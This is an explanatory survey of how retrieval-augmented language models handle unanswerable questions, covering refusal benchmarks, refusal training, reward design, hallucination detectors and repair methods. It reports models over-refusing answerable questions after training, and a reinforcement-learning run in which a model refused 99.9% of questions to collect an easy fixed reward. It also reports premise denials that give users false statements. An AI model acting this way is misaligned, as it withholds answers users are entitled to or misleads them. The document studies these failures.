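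The extra detail in users' questions can have a similar effect. Each DeclineCraft question opens with a short scenario, and for 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the default search returned a page the scenario came from. Removing the scenarios raised correct refusals from 50.9% to 57.4% across ten models. A benchmark of short questions without scenarios would therefore make models look better at refusing than they are.

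### Premise denial

With thinking switched on, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B answered the copper armour question by stating that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give 0 points. It then gave the figure for golden armour in case the user had meant that. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial, which is an answer stating that something in the question does not exist when the sources merely don't mention it.

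A premise denial gives the user a false statement, even though it can look cautious. A player who has just picked up the armour will notice the error, but someone asking whether a new law applies to them may not, and a software agent may act on the reply without detecting it.

Responding correctly is difficult because some questions do contain false premises, such as that a musician developed neural networks. The system should correct those premises, but when asked about copper horse armour, it should say only that its documents don't cover it. Telling these cases apart requires considering whether what the question asks about could be newer than the documents.

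Without passages, thinking significantly lowered correct refusals for 8 of the 13 models with a thinking switch and raised them for none. Slightly more than half of the lost refusals became premise denials, and the rest became attempted answers. With passages, the average effect was close to zero because thinking raised correct refusals by an average of 11.6 percentage points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered them by the same amount for the other seven.

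More capable models were not reliably better at refusing unanswerable questions. Larger open-weight models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct refusals. Qwen3.5 27B, with one search and no thinking, had the highest accuracy of any configuration (77.2%) but correctly refused only 36.0% of the unanswerable questions.

One could object that the test is unfair because the prompt did not mention that the game might contain items newer than the documents. Stating the date of the collection would be easy and might prevent many of these denials, but Thakur and colleagues did not test this. When they counted denials as correct refusals instead of failures, the findings about retrieval still held, but those about thinking and release date changed.

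### Instructions to refuse

The simplest way to get a model to refuse is to ask it to, but the wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Thakur and colleagues gave nine model configurations one passage per question and a prompt from RefusalBench, another benchmark of refusals, that told them to answer only from the supplied text. The models refused 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt let them use their own knowledge, they refused 5% to 19% of the answerable questions.

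Many of the extra refusals followed the instruction correctly, because the single passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions. A strict instruction can therefore improve faithfulness while preventing users from getting accurate answers that the model could have given without the passage.

Instructions also fail when a passage contains the wrong answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) replaced the correct answers in passages with wrong ones. For example, he changed the name of a song's singer from "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer". He put each altered passage among four that did not contain the answer, and tested three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

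Setiawan explicitly told the models to refuse if the passages lacked the information. When he removed the right passage, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When he supplied the altered passage, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason first reduced the answer rate only to 37.8% and led to more false refusals.

Setiawan counts any answer here as a failure, even a right one. That seems harsh, because a person who had only those five passages would probably also answer "Anne Archer". The passages are sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, and the answer is faithful to them. So the experiment shows more about the limits of refusal as a safeguard than about whether models recognise missing evidence. A model that refuses whenever evidence is missing will still repeat errors in the documents.

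Setiawan tried to catch the altered passages by comparing each answer with the one the model gave from memory. The system refused if the two disagreed and the model was confident in the remembered answer. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but with good passages the system also refused 49.8% of the questions the models had been getting right. A gentler version, which used a separate model to check whether any passage contradicted the remembered answer, lowered false refusals to 31.0% and answered 14.0% of misleading questions. Memory is an unreliable check here because the models got only 12.0% of these questions right without passages.

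In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) combines an instruction with a numerical gate. The gate calculates a "support deficit"

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

where A measures how far three answers to the same question agree, P how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C what share of the answer's main words appear in the passages. The system refuses if the model chooses to or if S exceeds 0.55.

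Hintsanen reports that combining the gate with the instruction gave 96% to 98% accuracy on 50 questions across three older OpenAI models. Accuracy includes correct refusals, and refusing was correct for 40 of the questions, so a program that always refused would score 80%. The gate alone scored about the same, at 76% to 82%. The instruction alone scored 98% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the same as the combination. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the combination scored 96% and the instruction alone 94%, a difference of one question.

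The gate did help in one case. On 100 further questions with no supporting text, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused as instructed only 62 times, and the gate blocked the other 38 answers. When two sources disagreed, however, the gate let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer 70% of the time. The gate measures only whether answers are consistent and use words from the passages, and these answers met both conditions because the models picked one side and repeated it.

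### The cost of training models to refuse

Training can make refusal depend less on the prompt's wording, but it can also make a model refuse less often. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a small Mistral model on 2,000 questions, replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". On MuSiQue, the original model refused 11.8% of questions and got 59.4% wrong, while the trained versions refused only 1.2% to 2.2% and got about 75% wrong. Joren and colleagues write in their introduction that fine-tuning can increase refusals, but this is true only compared with a model trained on the same questions without any "I don't know" answers.

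Trust-Align, which trains models to answer only from retrieved documents, has the opposite problem. On DeclineCraft, it raised correct refusals from 35.7% to 89.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.0% to 89.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. But the trained models attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger one.

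The models mostly did not single out the questions they were likely to get wrong, which makes their refusals harder to defend. The original 3-billion-parameter model scored 43.2% on the answerable questions that its trained version refused, not much below its overall score of 49.1%. When the trained models did answer, they were about as accurate as before.

Thakur and colleagues point out that the test allows models to answer from memory, which Trust-Align trains them not to do. That can explain only part of the loss, because the search returned the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions.

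Whether the training pays depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Counting partly right answers as half, the original 3-billion model gives about 344 right answers and 532 wrong ones over all 1,000 questions, while the trained model gives 159 and 178. The trained model scores higher when L is above about 0.5, but once L passes 0.9, refusing every question beats both. For the 7-billion model, the range in which training is the best choice is narrower still, from about 1.0 to 1.1. By contrast, Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly refused 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and scored 69.5% on the answerable ones without any such training. (It is much larger, and it also helped check the questions and grade the answers.)

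Abstain-R1, another model tested on DeclineCraft, lost less accuracy (from 49.1% to 44.9%) and correctly refused 87.7% of the unanswerable questions. Much of the improvement in refusals came from its special prompt, which raised correct refusals from 35.7% to 75.7% without training.

Irrelevant passages can make a refusal-trained model refuse questions it could otherwise answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions it could answer from memory. The model refused none of them without passages and 35.5% with ten irrelevant ones. After R-tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong, it refused 67.8%. Training with irrelevant passages in the prompt reduced the refusal rate to 27.0%, but that version did worse than the original model when one of the ten passages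 contained the answer.

Models did better with a procedure that measures their uncertainty with and without the passages, then decides whether to answer from memory, answer with the passages or refuse. With ten irrelevant passages, the version trained on such passages falsely refused 17.6% of the questions it could answer, compared with 46.2% under a single uncertainty limit. Because the procedure allows answers from memory, it suits uses where correctness matters more than faithfulness to the passages.

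### Rewarding refusals

Reinforcement learning can fail more dramatically. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches Wikipedia in several steps. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value r for refusing. Answering has the higher expected reward when the model's chance of being right is greater than r, so setting r at 0.05 should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right.

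The model refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. A model that has not yet learned to search well is presumably often wrong, whereas refusing is easy and always earns a reward. Once it refuses nearly everything, it has few chances to learn that searching earns more. The collapse did not happen when Zhang and colleagues taught the model to search by example beforehand. With r = 0.2, that model refused 23.9% of questions, and its accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

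Their own method makes the reward depend on the question. They estimate p from how often an earlier version of the model answered that question correctly, and set the basic reward for refusing at

1 − p^γ,

where γ controls how strongly training encourages the model to try. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns about 0.13 on a question that the earlier model got right half the time, and about 0.45 on one that it almost never got right. A further adjustment lowers the reward if the model starts refusing more than expected and raises it if the model refuses too little.

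For the model that had already learned to search, accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%, while the share of its attempted answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. That is about 23 fewer right answers and 157 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 questions. The fixed reward of 0.2 prevented about as many wrong answers but led to 64 fewer right ones. This is decent evidence that the reward should depend on the question, though it comes from one small model, and the benchmarks contain only questions that have answers.

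Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, report an even better trade-off. Their reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the response and web documents, and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns as much as a right answer. With this reward alone, a model could easily earn the maximum by always refusing, but training also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

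After training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's wrong answers on PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The abstract reports this as 44.4% fewer, but that is the drop in percentage points, and the relative drop is 62%. The model refused to answer 55.2% of the questions, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues required it to guess, it did as well as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

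The PopQA test shows that the model learned when not to rely on its memory. Because the test supplied no passages, it doesn't show how the model would respond to ten passages that are on topic but lack the answer, which is where R-tuning nearly doubled false refusals.

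## How detectors find unsupported statements in a finished answer

Even a model trained to refuse will sometimes write statements its passages don't support, so many systems also run a detector over the finished answer. Most detectors compare the answer with the passages and score it as a whole, claim by claim, or word by word.

### From an answer to a flag

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reproduces a RAGTruth answer to the question "How to explain quartiles?" (Quartiles cut a sorted list of numbers into four equal parts.) A claim-by-claim detector first splits the answer into separate claims. It then finds the closest text in the passages for each claim, and a model scores how well that text supports it. The next table shows three of the claims, with invented scores.

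| Claim in the answer | Closest text in the passage | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| The second quartile splits the data into two equal halves | The second quartile, or median, splits the data in half | 0.97 |
| The median is the middle value of the lower half | The second quartile, or median, splits the data in half | 0.35 |
| The third quartile splits off the highest 75% | The third quartile splits off the lowest 75%, or highest 25% | 0.06 |

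In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, for example, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compute such a score by asking a language model whether the text supports the claim, then dividing the probability it gives to "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Finally, the detector flags every claim that scores below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the last two claims here, while a threshold of 0.2 would flag only the last. Both claims are wrong, although the human annotation shown by Kovács and Recski marks only "highest 75%".

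Each step can fail. If the splitter leaves two facts in one claim, the detector can miss a false one when the other is true. If the search misses the sentence that supports a claim, the claim looks unsupported.

Two measures describe the results. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines them for sets of words, but they work equally well for claims or whole answers. If I is the set that is really unsupported and Î the set that the detector flags, then

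precision = |Î ∩ I| / |Î| and recall = |Î ∩ I| / |I|.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of unsupported items that the detector catches. A stricter threshold flags more items, which usually raises recall and lowers precision. F1 combines the two, so a detector that flags nearly everything can still have a high F1.

Longer answers are more likely to be flagged, because systems usually flag an answer if any part of it fails. If a detector has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each supported claim, and its errors are independent, it would flag about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰) of answers in which all 20 claims are supported.

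### Trained detectors and judges

| Kind of detector | What it needs | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Support model | Claims, and passages in manageable pieces | Evidence spread over several pieces |
| Word-by-word classifier | Training answers with the unsupported words marked | Material unlike the training data |
| Language model as judge | A prompt and a capable model | Many false alarms |
| Comparison of samples | Several answers to the same question | Errors that the model repeats |
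| Reading of internal activity | Access to a model's inner workings | Closed models and long passages |

A support model is trained to judge whether one text supports another. AlignScore, for example, cuts a document into pieces of about 350 tokens and estimates how strongly each piece supports a claim. This can fail when the evidence is spread across several texts. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a company that bought two startups in 2020, with each purchase mentioned in a different text. Together the texts support the claim that the company bought two startups that year, but neither does alone.

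Word-by-word classifiers check the answer directly, without splitting it into claims. LettuceDetect takes the passages, question and answer as one input and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. It then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a flagged span. Kovács and Recski trained it on RAGTruth's human labels. The larger version has 396 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and the system can check 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor.

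Most words in most answers are supported. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) reports that giving the rare unsupported words extra weight in training made a similar classifier flag too much, which raised recall but lowered precision.

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge without further training, using only instructions, the passages and the answer. Changing the instructions can alter how strict it is. Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge RAGTruth's question-answering responses. Adding three examples to the prompt barely changed the results. After they ran this longer prompt through Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool, recall rose from 88% to 96%, but precision fell from 49% to 37%.

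### Comparing several answers

If a model is inventing a detail, it may invent a different one each time. SelfCheckGPT uses this idea by generating more answers to the same question and checking whether they agree with the original. Semantic entropy measures the disagreement among the samples. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, usually by checking whether each implies the other, and calculates

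H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of meaning k. The simplest estimate of pₖ is the share of sampled answers with that meaning.

Suppose a system answers a question about the best weeks for a 3D ultrasound ten times. "24 to 30 weeks" and "between weeks 24 and 30" count as one meaning. If all ten answers agree, H = 0. If five give 24 to 30 weeks and five give 20 to 32, H = log 2, or about 0.69. If all ten differ in meaning, H = log 10, or about 2.30.

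Entropy measures only how consistent a model's repeated answers are, so a model that misreads a passage the same way every time scores zero even though the passage doesn't support its answer. Long answers can also raise the entropy when they are all supported, because each one picks different facts from the same passages.

MetaRAG varies the claim instead of generating more answers. Sok, Luz and Haddam, in *MetaRAG*, have a model write N reworded versions of each claim and N versions that say the opposite. A judge then checks every version against the passages. A reworded version gets a penalty of 0 if the passages support it, 1 if they contradict it and 0.5 if the judge is unsure. For an opposite version, the 0 and the 1 swap places. The claim's score is its average penalty,

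S = (sum of all penalties)/2N,

and the answer's score is that of its worst claim.

The false claim about the third quartile should do badly on both tests. The passage contradicts a rewording of the claim, "the upper quartile marks off the top 75%", and supports the version with "lowest 75%". Each result gets a penalty of 1.

Baseless additions are harder to classify. If the passages contain nothing about a claim, the judge should be unable to confirm or reject any version of it, which gives a score of exactly 0.5. Sok and colleagues also use 0.5 as their threshold, but they write in one place that the system flags scores above it and in another that it also flags scores equal to it. The difference matters a lot because baseless additions are the most common error in RAGTruth's question answering.

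One of the best versions of MetaRAG averaged 92% precision and 96% recall over five reruns. But the test had only 67 answers from a company's private documents, and Sok and colleagues picked the best of 26 versions using those same answers, so results on new answers would probably be worse.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Some detectors use the values a language model computes as it processes the answer. *SIRIN* (2026), a software toolkit for building these detectors, can collect the model's internal representation of each token, its attention to other tokens, and the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Lookback Lens, for example, compares the model's attention to the supplied passages with its attention to the text it has already written.

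CORTEX, a detector by Furumai and colleagues, compares a model's internal representations with and without the passages. The researchers assume that the passages should affect a supported word more than an invented one. However, the passages might barely affect a supported word if earlier words in the answer already contain the relevant information. CORTEX therefore also tracks how the passages' influence travels through those earlier words, which reduces false alarms.

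Metropolitansky and Larson note that such methods often don't work with closed models, whose owners don't expose these numbers. Long passages are also a problem. When Chen and colleagues ran ReDeEP, another such detector, it couldn't process 14% to 22% of the responses in their TRIVIA+ benchmark. Its F1 was 61% to 63% on RAGTruth and about 53% on TRIVIA+.

### Precision and recall on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+

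The next table gives percentages for whole answers to questions. Kovács and Recski report the figures for LettuceDetect and RAG-HAT, an eight-billion-parameter detector from 2024. The rest come from Chen and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | RAG-HAT | 76.5 | 73.1 |
| RAGTruth questions | LettuceDetect, large version | 65.9 | 75.0 |
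| RAGTruth questions | Mistral 7B, trained on RAGTruth | 64.4 | 70.0 |
| RAGTruth questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 48.2 | 85.6 |
| RAGTruth questions | SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.3 | 91.9 |
| TRIVIA+ | Mistral 7B, trained on TRIVIA+ | 58.1 | 77.2 |
| TRIVIA+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 60.1 | 82.1 |
| TRIVIA+ | SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 72.8 |

SelfCheckGPT's 92% recall on RAGTruth is less impressive given that it flagged about four in five of the test answers. The published figures imply that about 18% of those answers contained something unsupported, so flagging every answer would have given 100% recall and 18% precision. SelfCheckGPT may have flagged too many partly because it compared answers written by older models with answers from Claude, and different models can give different answers without either being wrong.

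RAGTruth scores have improved slowly. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a new two-billion-parameter LettuceDetect. Its F1 for whole answers is 81.8% over all three RAGTruth tasks, compared with 79.2% for the 2025 version and 83.9% for RAG-HAT. When marking the exact unsupported text, it has 60% precision and 55% recall, about the same as the 2025 version (65% and 54%).

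Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model may well be a better judge. But tests on computer code show that larger and newer judges still make some of the same mistakes.

### Code, tool output and long documents

Kovács and colleagues tested detectors on proposed fixes to software, about half of which contained an error. LettuceDetect, a 2025 detector trained only on ordinary text, marked the unsupported parts with 11% precision and 37% recall. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter judge from 2026, reached 13% precision and 59% recall with a prompt written for the task. MiniCheck-7B, a support model that judges whole answers, had 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67%, the same scores that flagging every answer would give.

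These detectors often flagged correct new code because it wasn't in the existing software. But a fix has to add or change something, so the detector must judge whether the change follows from the request. After training on such material, the new LettuceDetect reached 60% precision and 61% recall. A language model had inserted the errors, so the detector may perform worse on errors that occur naturally.

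Answers written from the output of a tool, such as a database or calculator, cause similar trouble. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, trained the same small Qwen model on different datasets and measured how well it located errors in such answers. They report only F1, which was 44% after training on RAGTruth and 79% after training on their own data. For values that contradicted the tool's output, the scores were 22% and 72%. Most of the errors were also artificial, which gives an advantage to a model trained on errors made the same way.

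Every detector that Chen and colleagues tested did worse on long passages. On TRIVIA+, the Claude judge's F1 fell from 71% with passages under 1,000 characters to 62% with passages over 5,000, and the trained Mistral detector's F1 fell from 73% to 50%.

### Tracing a claim through several steps

Some systems summarise documents, summarise the summaries and then write an answer. An error can enter at any stage, and the original documents may be too long to check at once. VeriTrail, a Microsoft research system, works backwards from the answer. For each claim, a language model selects relevant sentences from the texts that led directly to the answer, then judges whether they fully support the claim. VeriTrail repeats this with the texts those were written from until it reaches the original documents. The model selects sentences by identifier and software looks up the wording, so the model can't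 invent a quotation, though it also writes its own summary of the evidence.

Microsoft's blog post *VeriTrail* describes how the detector of that name checks two claims. The first is that there have been legislative efforts to address the high cost of diabetes supplies in the US. VeriTrail traces this in four rounds to a quotation about a proposed cap on insulin prices in North Carolina. The second is that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. The closest earlier text says that disposal and repair problems "may also contribute" to slow sales, and a text one step further back says only that such problems influence the Chinese market. After finding insufficient support in two rounds, VeriTrail stops and places the error in the final answer.

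Users choose how many failed rounds in a row it takes to flag a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson tested limits of one and three on summaries of 22 books and on answers to 20 questions about a collection of 1,479 news articles. The next table gives precision and recall for unsupported claims, as percentages.

| Method | Books: precision | Books: recall | News: precision | News: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
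| VeriTrail, one failed round | 44.1 | 86.5 | 55.1 | 89.8 |
| VeriTrail, three failed rounds | 75.6 | 70.8 | 84.5 | 55.9 |
| Search for passages, then judge | 39.6 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 57.5 |
| AlignScore | 26.8 | 61.5 | 37.6 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, given as much source text as fits | 68.0 | 17.7 | 60.7 | 29.1 |

Requiring three failures gives VeriTrail more chances to find evidence it overlooked, so it wrongly flags fewer supported claims but misses more unsupported ones. GPT-4.1 Mini could process an entire book at once, but it missed more than four-fifths of the unsupported claims in the summaries. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. VeriTrail's advantage depends on keeping every intermediate text, which many systems don't do.

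### Blocking words during generation

A detector can also run while the model is still writing. A language model produces one token at a time by scoring the possible next tokens and choosing among the most likely. *LettucePrevent* (Beccard, July 2026) describes a system that checks the top candidates before the model chooses. If a candidate would introduce something unsupported, the system sharply lowers its score, so the model will probably write something else.

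The simplest version checks only numbers and blocks any that don't appear in the passages. When three older models wrote news summaries, it cut invented numbers written as digits by 65% to 86% and increased running time by only 5% to 9%. Beccard's thesis, *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), reports a reduction of 52% to 65% when invented numbers written as words are also counted.

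This check is useful and takes little compute, but it is crude. If the passages give revenue of 2,400 million one year and 3,100 million the next, it would block a correct statement that revenue grew by 29%. It would also miss the ultrasound error from RAGTruth, because the wrong weeks appear in the passage.

For other kinds of error, Beccard trained a 68-million-parameter detector that reads only from left to right. The original LettuceDetect is designed for complete answers, so it is poorly suited to half-written sentences. The new detector did slightly better than LettuceDetect on unfinished text, but its F1 was only 39%. The next table shows how many unsupported stretches of text the models wrote with and without the new detector.

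| Model | Without | With | Change | Extra time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,808 | 1,741 | −3.7% | 7.7 seconds |
| Mistral 7B | 2,232 | 2,269 | +1.7% | 10.6 seconds |
| Llama 2 7B | 2,837 | 2,082 | −26.6% | 72.1 seconds |

Only the change for Llama 2 is statistically significant. Beccard attributes this to differences in how models split text into tokens. One model might treat a long word as a single token, while another splits it into three. A detector trained on one way of splitting text may have to classify fragments that were absent from its training data. Beccard trained the detector with Llama 3.1's tokens and considers Llama 2 a match.

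The way a model splits text probably does matter, but these results are weak evidence for it. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and Llama 2 only 32,000, so the two don't match closely. The system also checked every token from Llama 2, but with the other two models it skipped the check whenever the model was confident enough in its next token. More frequent checking could explain both the larger reduction and the much longer running time. Testing all three models with the same settings would help separate the explanations.

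The original LettuceDetect found more unsupported stretches in Llama 2's answers than in Mistral's, the reverse of the order in RAGTruth. The results also don't show what the models wrote instead. A model that can't write a particular wrong number might write the right one, leave the number out, or use another wrong number from the passage.

### Why rare errors make false alarms common

Precision depends on both the detector and how common unsupported answers are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, roughly the rates Mulakkayala and colleagues measured for their detector on RAGTruth. The next table applies this detector to 1,000 answers from each of two systems.

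| | 30% unsupported | 3% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers flagged | 240 | 24 |
| Unsupported answers missed | 60 | 6 |
| Supported answers flagged | 70 | 97 |
| Supported answers passed | 630 | 873 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 23% | 80% |

In general, if b is the share of unsupported answers, r the recall and f the share of supported answers that the detector wrongly flags, the share of false alarms among the flags is

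f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + rb].

The detector is equally good in both columns, but four out of five of its flags are wrong when errors are rare. To bring that share back down to 23%, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.7% of supported answers instead of 10%. A stricter flagging standard could achieve this, but the detector would miss more errors.

VeriTrail's results show the same effect. With a limit of one failed round, it wrongly flagged about 17% of supported claims in the book summaries and 24% in the news answers. Yet its precision was lower for books, because only about 14% of the book claims were unsupported, compared with about 25% of the news claims.

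A detector will have lower precision at a company whose system is usually right than on a benchmark where half the answers are bad. GPT-4's error rate on RAGTruth's questions was already about 5% in 2023. A better model's errors may be subtler, which would lower recall too.

### What a support check misses

A support check treats the passages as true, so it misses errors in the source. It also misses errors that a rewriter added, unless it has the original text.

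Omissions are hard to detect because the answer has no words to mark. Suppose a pregnant woman asks about ibuprofen for back pain, and the passage says that it helps but is unsafe in the third trimester. The answer "Ibuprofen can help with back pain" is fully supported but could be dangerous. Ivanov and colleagues treat omissions as a separate kind of error, on which their Qwen model had an F1 of 93% after training on examples of omissions, but only 13% after training on RAGTruth. So a detector can learn to find missing information, but it has to check what the question requires as well as what the answer contains.

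A reply can also fail to address the question, as the ultrasound answer did. LettuceDetect takes the question as input, but its training labels mark unsupported words, not irrelevant ones, so catching these replies requires a separate relevance check.

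## Refusing, deleting or repairing a flagged answer

Flagging an answer helps the user only if the system acts on the flag. The simplest action is to refuse, which removes the error along with everything else in the answer. Deletion and repair are meant to keep the good parts.

Mulakkayala and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth. According to a news article, a woman could get 15 years in prison. A model generated the sentence, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The article supports the prison term but not the date. The next table shows what a system could do about this claim. The results for deletion, substitution and rewriting come from their experiment, and the other results are invented.

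| Action | What the user reads | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "The documents don't answer this." | Losing a mostly good answer |
| Delete the claim | Nothing about the arrest or the prison term | Losing the supported half of a claim |
| Substitute source text | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." | Inserting a sentence that doesn't fit |
| Rewrite the claim | "She could face 15 years in prison." | Adding a new error |
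| Generate again | A new answer, perhaps without the date | Repeating the error |
| Pick the cleaner of two answers | The answer with fewer flags | Having two bad answers to choose from |

### Early repair systems

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) lets a model write an answer from memory and looks for evidence afterwards. A language model turns each point in the answer into a question, and a web search finds a snippet of evidence for each question. The model then checks whether the answer and the snippet agree, and edits the answer only if they don't.

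An editor could get a perfect score for support by replacing the answer with any retrieved document, so RARR's evaluation also measured how much of the original survived. On factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the edited answers kept their original intent. An older editor, EFEC, reached 48.3% but kept the intent of only 16% of answers, often because it reduced a whole answer to one sentence.

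RARR also made some answers worse. It changed a television series' network from NBC to MeTV because a web page advertised the series on MeTV, which was showing reruns. In another, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. When it found no evidence for a claim, it usually left the claim in, which is a serious weakness because baseless additions are common.

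Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own answers without consulting any documents. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final list omits her. The better versions leave the draft out of the prompt when the model answers the test questions, because a model tends to repeat its own errors when they are in the prompt.

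On list questions like this one, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Checking does not always work by deletion, since on questions with several short answers it raised the share of right answers that the model found from 38% to 46%. The method depends on what the model knows, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that without outside data the model may confirm a wrong answer, especially in specialised fields.

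*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) also repairs answers without outside sources. A model plans how to check an answer, reasons through the plan, and rewrites the answer if it finds a problem. With GPT-3.5 on question answering, this reduced hallucinations by 72.5%, as judged by another model. But only 25.5% of the flawed answers became similar enough to the reference answer to count as acceptable. At least 47% were therefore no longer judged hallucinated but still failed the similarity test. That test may reject some correct answers with unusual wording, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

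### Choosing between answers and asking again

Niu and colleagues used a detector to choose between answers instead of editing them. For each of 450 RAGTruth test inputs, they took one answer from each of two models with similar error rates. One rule picked the answer with fewer flagged stretches of text, and a stricter rule delivered an answer only if it had none. The next table compares these rules with random choice. Its counts of clean answers (those with nothing marked as unsupported) are calculated from the published rates.

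| Models | Rule | Delivered | Unsupported | Clean answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | Random | 450 | 52.4% | 214 |
| | Fewer flags | 450 | 41.1% | 265 |
| | No flags | 328 | 19.3% | 265 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Random | 450 | 9.8% | 406 |
| | Fewer flags | 450 | 5.6% | 425 |
| | No flags | 448 | 4.8% | 426 |

Choosing the answer with fewer flags gave users more clean answers, which refusal alone can't do. For the weaker models, the strict rule left 122 inputs without an answer but delivered about as many clean answers as the lenient rule, so nearly all the answers it withheld must have contained something unsupported. These results are decent evidence for generating a second answer before refusing, although the detector was trained on the same corpus and the system has to generate two answers each time.

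Another option is to tell the model what the detector found and ask it to revise its answer. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried this on 450 RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B. According to a detector, 29 answers changed from hallucinated to clean when the model was told only that its answer had failed, and 36 did when it was also told which words were at fault. Human annotators had found unsupported content in about half of this model's test answers, so most of the flawed answers probably stayed flawed.

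### Deleting claims until an error bound is met

A system that deletes claims needs a threshold for deletion. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) sets it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to limit how often future ones occur.

Suppose people have labelled every claim in the answers to n calibration questions, and a program has given each claim a confidence score. For question i, let Vᵢ be the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or minus infinity if there isn't one. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one in position

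k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the acceptable error rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For every new answer, the system deletes all claims that score at or below the threshold. Then

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

To prove this, suppose the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions. Its V is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is no higher than the threshold with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Whenever V is no higher than the threshold, the method deletes every false claim in the new answer.

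With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, k is 30, so the threshold is the score of the highest-scoring false claim in the calibration set. A single false claim with a high score therefore determines how much the system deletes from every later answer.

The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the calibration questions and the labels are right. The error rate is also an average over all questions, so it can be much higher for a particular topic. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. The method also judges each claim separately, so it may keep one step in an argument after deleting another that the step depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) proposes keeping only claims that remain logically coherent together. That requires a map of which claims depend on which, and *Though Language Models Err While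 They Strive* (2026) notes that such a map may not be available in practice.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 without retrieval, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from about 25% to 80%, while the method kept about half the claims. That trade is reasonable for a biography, which can lose a few details and still be useful, but a short factual answer may have only one claim that matters.

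The results for RAG are less encouraging. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports that 95.8% to 97.2% of answers were fully supported at a 95% target. But those figures count empty answers as supported, and only 9.7% to 51.4% of the answers had any claims left.

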